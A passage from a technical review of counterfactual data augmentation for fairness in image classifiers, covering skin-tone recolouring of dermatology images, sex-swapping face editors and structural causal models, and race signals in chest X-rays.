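
The second row, which averages five training runs, shows a clear benefit. So does a related test that placed 150 lesions on six skin tones. Changing the tone reversed the diagnosis in 19.8% of cases after training without the copies and in 5.4% after training with them. But these test images are photographs altered by the same kind of program that made the training copies, which favours the method, as with Lu and colleagues' bias score.

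On real photographs of darker skin, ChromaSwap got two more images right out of 100. The accuracy gap between the ordinary and dark-skin tests narrowed from 20.8 to 17.6 points, partly because accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell slightly. The two sets of photographs came from different clinics and cameras, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of skin tone alone.

The classifier trained on all the originals did far better on darker skin, and adding melanoma copies cut its accuracy by 19 points. This comparison also changes the balance between diagnoses, but the one-sided swap is a likely cause of the drop, because only melanomas had synthetic backgrounds and so a synthetic background became a sign of melanoma.

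Attia and Mukherjee put more weight on the 63 dark-skin photographs that most resemble the training data, where the balanced classifier scored 81.0% without copies and 79.4% with them. They argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for errors on images unlike its training data. But the method is supposed to help the patients whose photographs differ from that data. On the other 37 images, the classifier with balanced copies was right 16 times, worse than tossing a coin, while the one trained on all the originals was right 28 times.

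The choice of skin tones didn't seem to matter either. Replacing the background with random textures gave 81.6% on the altered test, compared with 81.0% for ChromaSwap in a single run. An earlier version that used a flat colour gave only 56.4%. Attia and Mukherjee accept that the benefit comes from varying the background, and that realistic skin tones are only one way to do it.

### The argument against using a generator

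A trained image generator could also make the copies, as researchers have done with faces. Attia and Mukherjee chose a rule instead, mainly because the photographs a generator would need to learn what lesions look like on dark skin are missing, so its dark-skin images would be "extrapolation rather than observation". They add that a generator might alter a lesion's border or colours, which could make the label wrong. They also argue that changing the whole image makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the background.

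Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, give some support to the first point. They trained a generator on about 500,000 dermatoscope images labelled with details such as the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type. When they asked for higher types, the skin in the generated images didn't get steadily darker. Skin in the real comparison photographs didn't get steadily darker with higher labelled types either, so the generator may have reproduced the labels faithfully.

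Extrapolating from light skin to dark skin can still help. Wang, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *From Majority to Minority*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on images from the web, using 1,228 photographs of seven conditions on light skin. They then added the dark-skin images it generated to the training data of three classifiers, whose accuracy on 291 real photographs of dark skin rose by 2.5, 3.3 and 7.1 percentage points. When they also trained the generator and the classifiers on 56 real dark-skin photographs, adding the generated images raised accuracy by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.0 points. Some of the improvement may simply come from having six times as many training images, but the evidence of a benefit on real dark skin is stronger than for either rule-based method.

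### An unchanged lesion can be the wrong lesion

Copying a lesion pixel for pixel keeps the label correct only if the program has found the lesion. Attia and Mukherjee compared their automatic outlines with dermatologists' outlines of 2,332 lesions. On average, the area inside both outlines was 42% of the area inside at least one. A simple brightness threshold did better, at 55%, though they expect it to work less well on dark skin. For 4.1% of the images, the overlap was below 10%, so the program had either missed most of the lesion, in which case it could paint over a melanoma and still label the copy "melanoma", or included far too much skin, which would keep its original tone.

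Even if the lesion is outlined perfectly, changing only the skin around it doesn't make a valid copy, because melanin also colours lesions. *Basal cell carcinoma in dark skin* (Valadares, Freitas and colleagues, 2026) examined 76 cases of this common skin cancer in Brazilian patients with skin types IV and V. Pigment covered more than 70% of the surface in 45% of the tumours. Even among pigmented tumours on lighter skin, only 7% to 13% are that heavily pigmented. Dense pigment can also hide the branching blood vessels that doctors look for. Pasting a pale tumour with visible vessels onto brown skin therefore creates an image unlike most real cases, and a classifier trained on such images may not learn to recognise typical tumours on brown skin.

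The appearance of moles also varies with skin tone. Moles on children with darker skin most often have a net-like pattern with a dark centre, according to the review *Exploring Pediatric Dermatology in Skin of Color* (Karampinis, Toli and colleagues, 2024). In one study of Hispanic adolescents, everyone with type II skin had moles with a pattern of small round spots, while the net-like pattern dominated in types IV and V.

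A new background also changes the contrast between the lesion and the skin. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that how well programs outlined lesions correlated more strongly with this contrast than with skin tone. Real moles on dark skin are often dark brown, so a light brown mole on a dark synthetic background may have much less contrast than they do.

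The problem is worse for rashes and inflammation. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that ChromaSwap "applies directly" to conditions such as eczema and pressure injuries because it leaves the affected area unchanged. But they also note that inflammation that looks red on light skin often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A valid copy would have to change that colour, whereas ChromaSwap would leave a bright red patch on dark skin. The labels can differ too. In one dataset, *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) found that the odds of annotators recording redness were about 83% lower on dark skin than on light skin with the same disease. The annotators may have missed some redness, or less of it may have been visible.

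One alternative is to recolour the lesion together with the skin. Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* that no single number can describe skin colour in a photograph, because it also depends on blood flow, lighting and camera settings. They trained a network to separate an image's overall colour from its structure, so that it can apply the colour of one photograph to another. A correction step restores scars and ink marks that the network would otherwise recolour. Classifiers trained on the recoloured images told malignant from benign lesions with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an earlier augmentation method, a difference smaller than the usual variation between training runs. The method can darken a mole along with the surrounding skin, but it won't change the mole's structure, for example from a pattern of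 round spots to a net.

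## Editing photographs of faces

A program can darken the skin around a mole with a formula because it mainly has to shift one colour. Making a face look older, or like the other sex, also changes its shape and texture. The jaw widens or narrows, stubble or wrinkles appear, and each change alters the shadows around it. In text, a program can use a list of word pairs because a word like "she" means much the same thing wherever it occurs. A similar list would not work for pixels, because each pixel gives only the colour at one point, which may be on a cheek in one photograph and on a curtain in the next. People judge a face's sex or age from relations among thousands of pixels, and these relations differ from face to face.

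Researchers train a neural network to make copies of photographs in which the person's sex is changed. The network learns from photographs how men's and women's faces differ, but it also learns whatever else differs between the men and women in those photographs, such as makeup, so it may change features that sex doesn't cause. Even a network that has learned its photographs perfectly may produce the wrong copy, because photographs of different people don't show how any one of them would have looked as the other sex.

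### How the editors work

Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. Once the generated faces are realistic, a researcher can look for a direction in the space of codes that widens smiles, for example, and edit a face by moving its code in that direction. In 2019, Denton and colleagues used such edits to measure counterfactual fairness. But their GAN learned without labels for sex, age or race, so its codes mix these features, and changing one can change the others.

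Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, tried to separate sex from everything else. They adapted an encoder-decoder, which works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses a photograph x into a list of numbers E(x).
2. A decoder rebuilds the photograph from E(x) and a separate number a, which stands for the person's sex. Training makes the rebuilt image D(E(x), a) as close as possible to x.
3. A discriminator tries to guess a from E(x), and training adjusts the encoder until the guesses fail. The decoder then has to get its information about sex from a.
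4. To edit a face, the program changes a and runs the decoder again.

To limit unwanted changes, the program keeps only its changes to facial skin and restores the original hair and background. It also treats features such as smiling and youth as separate inputs and holds them fixed, because they may be correlated with sex or race in the training photographs.

Joo and Kärkkäinen used edited photographs to test classifiers rather than to train them. They collected pictures of people in 129 occupations and made seven versions of each face, ranging from very masculine to very feminine. They submitted these to commercial image-labeling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they fitted a line to its frequency as the faces became more feminine, and used the slope to measure the service's bias. The labels followed real gender gaps in occupations such as nursing and science.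 The services responded less to changes in apparent race.

Most recent editors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. These models can start from pure noise and clean it up step by step until a picture emerges, with a written description guiding each step. Jung and colleagues used one such editor, InstructPix2Pix, to change the sex of people in CelebA and LFW. InstructPix2Pix takes a photograph and an instruction such as "turn the woman into a man". One setting controls how closely the result resembles the photograph, and the face hardly changes if it is too high. Another controls how strongly the result follows the instruction, and if it is too high, the result may look like a different person.

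### Does sex cause long hair?

A valid copy must change every visible feature that sex causes and nothing else. Jung and colleagues list these features as facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin, brow ridge, cheekbones, lips and hairline. The person's identity, expression, hair colour and hair length should stay the same.

Many of the women in CelebA wear makeup, and InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it when turning a woman into a man. Jung and colleagues say that makeup is not a sex characteristic, but they accepted these copies because they would otherwise have had to discard too many over makeup alone. The copies therefore change at least one feature that, by the researchers' own definition, sex doesn't cause.

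Other researchers set different limits on what an edit may change. The instructions in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* allow the hairstyle and accessories to change if the edited face would otherwise look incoherent, but keep the body and clothes unchanged. This can put a feminine face on a masculine body. When the researchers looked only at images in which the face and body matched, the differences between men and women remained, so the mismatches don't explain them.

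The disagreement is about what "sex" means in the causal graph. If it means bodily characteristics, it doesn't cause long hair, and a valid copy of a photograph of a long-haired woman shows a long-haired man. If it also includes the customs that apply to women, long hair is partly an effect of sex and should often change too. Photographs can't determine which definition to use. The developer of a classifier that detects blond hair may not need to choose, because neither sex nor hair length should affect the result. Copies that varied both would be less faithful to the narrower definition but might work better as training data.

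### Changes that nobody asked for

Newer editors produce more realistic faces but still change too much. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six of them sequences of four instructions, such as adding a hat or dyeing the hair, and evaluated about a million images. On average, the editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev was much worse than the other five, which made 14 to 22 on CelebA. Several editors turned hair brown when asked only for a bob cut. A language model counted the changes, and it agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, so the exact totals are uncertain.

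The unrequested changes were more common in photographs of men, especially men with dark skin, and of older people. Edited copies of some groups will therefore contain more errors than those of others, and a classifier trained on them could learn from this difference. Nair and colleagues also left out instructions to change the jaw or nose because these affect a person's identity. Changing someone's apparent sex requires such edits, so it may well go wrong more often than adding a hat.

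Editing can also change skin colour. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that editors lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of their outputs. They lightened it in 72% to 75% of the portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. An edit meant to change only a Black woman's age could therefore also change her apparent race.

### Structural causal models and the three-step procedure

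An editing model that learns only from correlations cannot determine which features should change together. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe a collection of photographs in which most older people are men and most younger people are women. A model trained on it may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. Changing only the requested feature can also be wrong, because ageing should sometimes turn hair grey.

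A structural causal model specifies what follows from a change. It has a function for each variable:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The parents of Xᵢ are the variables with arrows pointing to it in the causal graph. The noise term Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. A computer can then work out a counterfactual in three steps, which De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) set out in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*:

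1. **Abduction.** Infer the person's noise terms from what is known about them.
2. **Action.** Set the attribute to its new value, regardless of what normally determines it.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything the attribute affects, using the same noise terms.

Suppose a person's wrinkle score is half their age plus noise. Ann is 30 and has a score of 18, so her noise term is 3. With the same noise term, her score at 60 would be 30 + 3 = 33. Beth is also 30 but has a score of 12, so her noise term is −3 and her score at 60 would be 27. Giving both women the average score for a 60-year-old, 30, would erase the difference between them. Changing their age doesn't change their sex, because the causal graph has no arrow from age to sex, even if the two are correlated in the data.

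In a photograph, the noise includes the person's identity, pose, lighting and background. An encoder can estimate it, and so can a diffusion model run in reverse, from the photograph to noise. The diffusion model then runs forwards with the new attribute. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, describe a trade-off between controlling the attribute and keeping the person recognisable. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) mentions other editors that avoid the reverse run by making the change while they generate the image.

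### What photographs leave undetermined

The three steps give a definite answer only if the model is right. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the data can't show which model is right, however much of it there is. Their first result is that images and their labels almost never determine how an image should change, in the technical sense that the exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible models.

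Suppose that 20% of the young people and 60% of the old people in a dataset have grey hair. A developer wants to edit a photograph of a young person who doesn't have grey hair to show them at an older age. In one possible causal model, ageing turns hair grey. In another, an unrecorded factor determines both age and grey hair, and ageing itself has no effect on hair. The two models can produce exactly the same photographs and labels, but in the second, ageing the person would not turn their hair grey.

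A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair colour and no hidden common cause rules out the second model. But Pan and Bareinboim also show that even the images, labels and graph together don't determine the answer.

To see why, imagine 100 young people, of whom 20 have grey hair. If all of them were old, 60 would have it. The data and the graph establish this total but not which people are in it. Here are three models that fit:

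| Model | Grey when old, of the 20 already grey | Grey when old, of the 80 not yet grey | Chance for someone not yet grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Independent noise | 12 | 48 | 0.60 |
| Least overlap | 0 | 60 | 0.75 |

In the first model, each person has a fixed tendency to go grey. The 20 people with the strongest tendency are grey when young, and the 60 with the strongest are grey when old. In the second, whether a person is grey is random and independent at each age, so 60% of those who were grey when young are grey when old, as are 60% of those who weren't. In the third, no one who was grey when young would be grey when old.

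Most people would reject the third model because grey hair seldom regains its colour. If it never did, the first model would be correct and the answer would be exactly 0.5. Neither the graph nor the photographs contain this information about hair, but photographs of the same people taken decades apart could provide it. Researchers have almost no comparable data for sex and race.

A further problem is that the data may not determine how an edit should affect unlabelled features. Suppose smiling is unlabelled, and half of the young people and half of the old people in the photographs are smiling. Age may have no effect on smiling. Alternatively, each person might smile at only one of the two ages, half of them when young and the other half when old, so that ageing someone always reverses their expression. The second model is implausible, but it fits the data equally well and is consistent with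 a causal graph that allows age to affect unlabelled parts of the image.

### A guarantee for chosen features

Since the exact answer is out of reach, Pan and Bareinboim settle for a range. In the grey-hair example, the data and the graph limit the chance to

lowest = max(0, 1 − P(not grey | old) / P(not grey | young)) = 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5

highest = min(1, P(grey | old) / P(not grey | young)) = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75

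The user lists the features that matter, such as sex, age and hair colour. Pan and Bareinboim call a generator consistent if it reproduces the observed images and labels and its counterfactuals for the listed features stay within limits like these. An editor that never changes the hair fails, because its chance of changing it is 0, which is outside the limits. Ageing has no effect on sex, so the range for sex is a single value and a woman must remain a woman. They prove that any generator that fits the data and follows the graph is consistent.

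Pan and Bareinboim tested this on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. They generated the images by a known process in which large digits are less likely to have a bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave it red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. Their program stayed within the limits, while three earlier methods did not. One of those methods often changed the colour as well, because large digits tended to be red. For faces, they showed that their program could age women without turning them into men, but they relied on example images rather than measurements like these.

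The guarantee is useful, but it holds only if the graph is correct and the generator fits its data perfectly, which no real generator does. It also doesn't cover features that lack labels or aren't on the user's list, so a consistent generator can still reverse the smile in every photograph.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming more. They require that nothing unrecorded influences both the attribute and the image, and that the attribute's effect preserves people's ranking. Ann has more wrinkles than Beth at 30, so she must also have more at 60. An image has no single ranking because it consists of many numbers, so they use a condition for lists of numbers instead:

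(f(u₁) − f(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

Here u₁ and u₂ are two people's noise terms, f produces their images for the same attributes, and the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Roughly, the images can't differ in the opposite direction from the noise. The method finds a function that meets this condition by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible overall.

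In a test where the correct counterfactuals were known, each data point lay on its own ellipse, and its counterfactuals were the other points on that ellipse. The new method had an error of 0.76%, while an earlier method had an average error of 607%. This shows that the new method works when its assumptions hold. They may not hold for faces, because the way a celebrity dataset was collected could easily link sex or age to other things in the pictures.

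Researchers often check a generator in three ways instead. A copy with no attribute changed should match the original, a classifier should recognise the new attribute, and reversing the edit should restore the photograph. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can pass these tests and still be invalid. The model that reverses smiles would pass all three, because making the person young again would also restore the original expression. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adds a causal graph to an existing diffusion model, could undo its edits to glasses, smiles and mouths, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the edits were valid.

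### Asking people to reject bad copies

Jung and colleagues had people judge the edited photographs instead of building a causal model into their editor. The approved pairs make up the datasets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Most of the edits failed. On CelebA, annotators rejected 80% of the pairs that began with a man and 57% of those that began with a woman. On LFW, they rejected about 70% of each group.

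Five other annotators then checked the approved pairs and judged that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiles stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8% of cases, respectively. The test pairs therefore seem sound for these features, although they represent only the faces that the editor could edit successfully.

The copies used for training had no such check, and they also seem to have been made with quite different settings. For the test images, the weight on resembling the original was 1.8 and the weight on following the instruction was 7.5. For the training images, the paper gives these weights as 7.5 and 2.0. Unless it lists those two numbers in the wrong order, many training copies may have hardly changed.

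### Fewer changed predictions, but the same gap

The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so a classifier can rely on signs of sex instead of hair colour. The table repeats the first section's results for added copies and penalised pairs and compares them with those of other methods. "Changed" is the percentage of predictions that change when the person's sex does, and "gap" is the largest difference between the sexes under equalized odds, in percentage points.

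| Training | CelebA accuracy (%) | CelebA changed | CelebA gap | LFW changed | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 10.3 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Copies added | 95.4 | 4.7 | 44.7 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Pairs penalised | 94.1 | 2.5 | 51.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Reweighting, no copies | 95.2 | 5.5 | 24.2 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| Feature matching, no copies | 94.4 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Distillation with copies | 93.1 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

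Each figure is an average over four training runs. The gap after ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs, so the drop to 44.7 and the rise to 51.0 could both be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty makes the gap worse. Neither use of the copies did much to close the gap, though both clearly reduced the number of changed predictions.

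Two methods that used no altered images reduced the gap more than adding copies did. Reweighting gives more weight to rare combinations in training, such as blond men. It halved the gap on CelebA and reduced changed predictions almost as much as adding copies did, with nearly the same accuracy. Feature matching penalises differences between the sexes in the classifier's internal representations, and it did better than added copies on both CelebA measures. The copies had a clearer advantage on LFW, where reweighting did not reduce changed predictions. A developer who cares mainly about equal error rates should therefore try reweighting before building a face editor.

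The added copies may have had so little effect on the gap because the edits usually left hair length unchanged. A blond woman turned into a man usually still has long hair. The training data then contains many more blond men but hardly any more blond people with short hair, even though most real blond men have short hair.

### Testing the hair-length explanation

To check whether the classifiers relied on hair length, Jung and colleagues edited the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. They painted strokes by hand where hair should grow or disappear, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. Changing the hair length changed 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4% of the penalised classifier's. The penalty had made the second classifier ignore beards and jawlines, but that classifier apparently relied more on hair length instead. Lamparth and colleagues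 found a similar substitution when they penalised long answers from a chatbot.

Jung and colleagues' theorem, which the first section mentioned, limits how large the resulting gap can be. For a counterfactually fair classifier and people with the same true label,

gap ≤ average over the task features of the largest change in P(Ŷ) when only the proxy changes

The task features are the parts of the image that depend on the true label, such as hair colour. Because the classifier is counterfactually fair, its predictions depend only on these features and the proxy. The theorem assumes that, among people with the same label, the task features have the same distribution in both sexes and are unrelated to the proxy. Any remaining gap must therefore come from a difference in the proxy.

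For example, suppose a classifier labels dark-haired people as blond 50% of the time if their hair is long and 10% of the time if it is short. The gap between the error rates for women and men can't be larger than 40 points, and it would reach 40 only if all the women had long hair and all the men had short hair. If 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair, the classifier wrongly labels 42% of the women and 14% of the men as blond, a gap of 28 points.

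The assumption about task features may fail in practice. If the men labelled as blond tend to have darker hair than the women labelled as blond, a classifier could miss more of the men without using hair length. Other features could also act as proxies for sex. The researchers predicted hair length from the penalised classifier's internal representation with 65% accuracy, a fringe with 68% and a hat with 73%. All three are correlated with sex in these photographs, but the researchers only tested the effect of changing hair length.

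### Learning from an ordinary classifier

The team's remedy uses distillation, which trains one classifier, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is a classifier with ordinary training. For each photograph x and its copy x′, the program averages the teacher's internal representations of the two:

t = ½ (teacher(x) + teacher(x′))

It then trains the student to match this average for both images by adding a penalty to the loss:

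½ (‖student(x) − t‖² + ‖student(x′) − t‖²)

Both images have the same target, which pushes the student to treat them alike. Averaging should also cancel much of the information about sex. The student learns from the ordinary classifier, which is biased but relies less on hair length than the penalised one does, probably because it can use beards and jawlines instead. The student can pick up this weaker reliance on hair length while the averaging discourages it from using sex. The full method also includes the original pairing penalty.

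Distillation reduced the gap on CelebA from 47.1 points to 13.2, and changing the hair length now changed only 10.9% of predictions. On LFW the gap fell from 7.7 points to 1.9. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CelebA and 1.6 on LFW. The gap depended heavily on the choice of teacher. When the penalised classifier was the teacher, the gap was 34.5 points on CelebA and 9.3 on LFW, and the LFW gap was larger than with ordinary training.

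Distillation also improved accuracy on the edited CelebA photographs. The ordinary classifier labelled 77.2% of them correctly, the penalised one 75.2% and the distilled one 90.1%. The penalised classifier gave a photograph and its edited copy the same label more than 97% of the time, but that label was often wrong.

Since most of the unfiltered training copies were probably invalid, Jung and colleagues also tested how much bad copies matter. They used small pictures of animals and vehicles, in which random noise stood in for sex and a change in contrast stood in for hair length, so they could make perfect copies and then spoil some of them. Half of the spoiled copies hardly differed from the originals, and in the other half the correct label changed as well. With perfect copies, distillation left a gap of 7.3 points, and 2.9% of predictions changed. With 60% of the copies spoiled, the gap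 doubled to 14.9 points, but the share of changed predictions was almost the same, at 3.0%. A developer who checked only whether predictions stayed the same would not have noticed that most of the copies were bad.

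## Chest X-rays

Radiologists see no sign of a patient's race in a chest X-ray, yet neural networks can predict it from the image with high accuracy. So nobody can say which pixels an edit should change to swap the patient's race, or tell by eye whether the edit has worked. By contrast, people can check edited faces by eye, and Jung and colleagues' annotators rejected most of the faces they saw.

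### Race in images where experts cannot see it

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The team then looked for a simple explanation by trying to predict race from other information.

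| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without bone density information | 0.95–0.96 |

The signal was spread across the image. In most cases, the networks could predict race from a ninth of the X-ray almost as well as from the whole. They predicted it better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the full image. They still did well after a filter had removed so much detail that no anatomy was recognisable.

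A network can also encode information about race without being trained to do so. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation. The new layer achieved an AUC of 0.86, which shows that the representation contained information about race. As Sutariya and Petersen (2026) point out in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, this does not show that the network used that information for diagnosis.

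### How the hospital took the picture

Part of the signal probably comes from how staff take the X-rays. The beam usually passes through the chest from back to front when patients can stand, and often from front to back when they are in bed. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier research in which such technical settings contributed a lot to race detection. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, examined whether the signal lies in the grey levels rather than the body's structure. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the number of pixels of each shade of grey is enough to predict race, without the pixels' positions.

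In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program that describes the differences between two sets of X-rays. They used it to compare images that a race classifier had confidently labelled White with images it had confidently labelled Asian. Many of the differences it listed concerned treatment, such as where the tip of a catheter lay or how far a breathing tube sat above the point where the windpipe divides. Others concerned health, with more abnormalities in the "White" set. On a benchmark of 57 known differences, the program's first answer was right only 47% of the time.

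Equipment and local habits can't be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

These findings make it hard to define a valid copy. If catheters sit differently in White and Asian patients because they attend different hospitals, race did not cause the difference, so a copy that changes race should leave the catheter where it is, and the catheter remains a proxy for race. Moving it would weaken the correlation but break the second condition for a valid counterfactual.

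A developer can also try to remove some of the cues instead of swapping them. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a disease classifier. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the classifier's internal representation fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On images from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce race prediction. Blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings lowered the race AUC at the other hospital more, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC to 0.696.

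Even their uncropped classifier encoded race much more weakly than the one in *Reading Race*. They used only frontal views and one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) report in *Drop the shortcuts* that ordinary augmentation of this kind makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

### Three ways to change one variable

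Sex is easier to work with than race because it affects visible anatomy. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) used this attribute to test whether a causal graph makes generated X-rays more useful for training. They studied pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall.

Their graph has three arrows. Age affects the risk of effusion, age reduces lung volume, and effusion reduces lung volume because the fluid compresses the lung. The generator also takes sex as an input, but the graph doesn't connect it to anything else. When a developer changes one variable, the program has to decide what happens to the others, and the team compared three strategies:

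- **Hold fixed.** Every other variable keeps its value.
- **Update by correlation.** The other variables take values that are typical of patients with the new value, whatever the direction of cause and effect.
- **Update along the arrows.** Only the variables that the changed one affects are recomputed, using the three-step procedure from the previous section.

The strategies disagree about what else should change:

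| Change requested | Hold fixed | Correlation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an effusion | Nothing | Older patient, smaller lungs | Smaller lungs |
| Make the patient older | Nothing | Higher risk of effusion, smaller lungs | Higher risk of effusion, smaller lungs |
| Shrink the lungs | Nothing | Older patient, higher risk of effusion | Nothing |

In the first row, the correlation strategy draws a new age from P(age | effusion), the age distribution of patients with an effusion. In the team's data, patients with an effusion averaged 63.1 years and those without averaged 58.7, so this strategy tends to raise a patient's age when it adds fluid. The causal strategy keeps the patient's age the same because an effusion doesn't affect age.

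### Coloured digits with a known answer

No one knows how a real patient's X-ray would have looked with a different disease, so Ibrahim and colleagues began with images of handwritten digits, whose causal rules they wrote themselves. In one set, the digit influenced its own colour and the background colour, but neither colour influenced anything else. They scored each counterfactual copy by the log-likelihood of its features under the true rules, where values closer to zero are better.

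| Variable changed | Feature scored | Hold fixed | Correlation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Digit's colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Digit's colour | Background colour | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |

Changing the digit should change its colour, and holding the colour fixed gave results that were about a third as probable. Changing the digit's colour should leave the background unchanged. The correlation strategy did worst on this test and also tended to change the digit itself. Across four graphs, the causal strategy was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

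The team then kept the data from one of these sets but reversed the arrows in the program's graph. With the arrows reversed, the causal strategy did as badly as the worse of the other two in every test. The other two weren't affected because neither uses the direction of the arrows. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a developer who is unsure of the graph may be better off not using one.

The X-ray graph has no arrows that are obviously backwards, but it is incomplete. It has no arrow from sex to lung volume, although men have larger lungs than women on average. It also omits heart failure, which causes effusions and becomes more common with age.

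### Scoring copies without the truth

For X-rays, researchers must rely on the three checks from the previous section, which any correct counterfactual would pass. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns these checks into scores. Let f(x, a, a′) be the copy of image x with the attribute changed from a to a′, and d be a distance between images.

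- **Composition** is d(x, f(x, a, a)), the distance between the original and a copy with no attribute changed. Repeating the operation many times exposes small errors, because they accumulate.
- **Reversibility** is d(x, f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a)), the distance that remains after the change is reversed.
- **Effectiveness** measures whether the attribute in the copy is really a′, usually according to a classifier.

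A perfect model scores zero on the first two, but so does a program that always returns the original image, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) observes. That program would fail on effectiveness, so the three scores have to be read together. Improving one often makes another worse. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not report composition for diffusion models with a setting that strengthens the requested attribute, because the score is ill-defined for them. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter version that makes several changes one at a time, then all at once, and compares the results.

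Effectiveness is the hardest metric to trust in this setting. Monteiro and colleagues warn that the classifier used to measure it may rely on a shortcut if attributes are correlated in its training data. A classifier that recognises race partly from exposure settings would count a copy as successful when only the exposure had changed, and no radiologist could correct the error.

Ibrahim and colleagues adapted these scores to test whether each strategy changed the right variables. They made copies of X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford, and used separate classifiers to predict the age, disease and lung volume in each copy.

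| Variable changed | What they checked | Hold fixed | Correlation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Error in age (years) | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Lung volume | Error in age (years) | 3.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Lung volume | Effusion wrongly flipped | 32% | 56% | 31% |

The first two rows match the digit test. The correlation strategy changed the patient's age when it shouldn't have. But in the third row all three strategies did badly. Holding the disease fixed and following the arrows should both leave the effusion unchanged, yet it appeared or disappeared in about 30% of copies. A developer who kept the original labels would have mislabelled those images. Some of these changes may be classifier errors, since the classifier could mistake small lungs for a sign of fluid. When the team asked for a change in the effusion itself, only 6% to 7% of copies had the wrong disease status.

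### Breaking an artificial link between sex and disease

To test the synthetic images as training data, Ibrahim and colleagues selected X-rays from CheXpert so that most of the men were healthy and most of the women had an effusion. At a bias level of 90%, for example, 90 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women would be healthy. The generator then produced one synthetic image per real one in the opposite proportions, adding 10 healthy men and 90 healthy women, so that half of each sex was healthy in the combined data. The team trained a classifier on this mixture and tested it on real X-rays without the artificial link between sex and effusion.

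They made the synthetic images in two ways. One was to alter a real X-ray, which they describe as changing the disease and updating the other variables. Unlike in most of the copies discussed so far, the label changes and sex stays the same. This is also why the graph could make a difference. Nothing in the graph is connected to sex, so if the program had changed only sex, the three strategies would have required the same changes.

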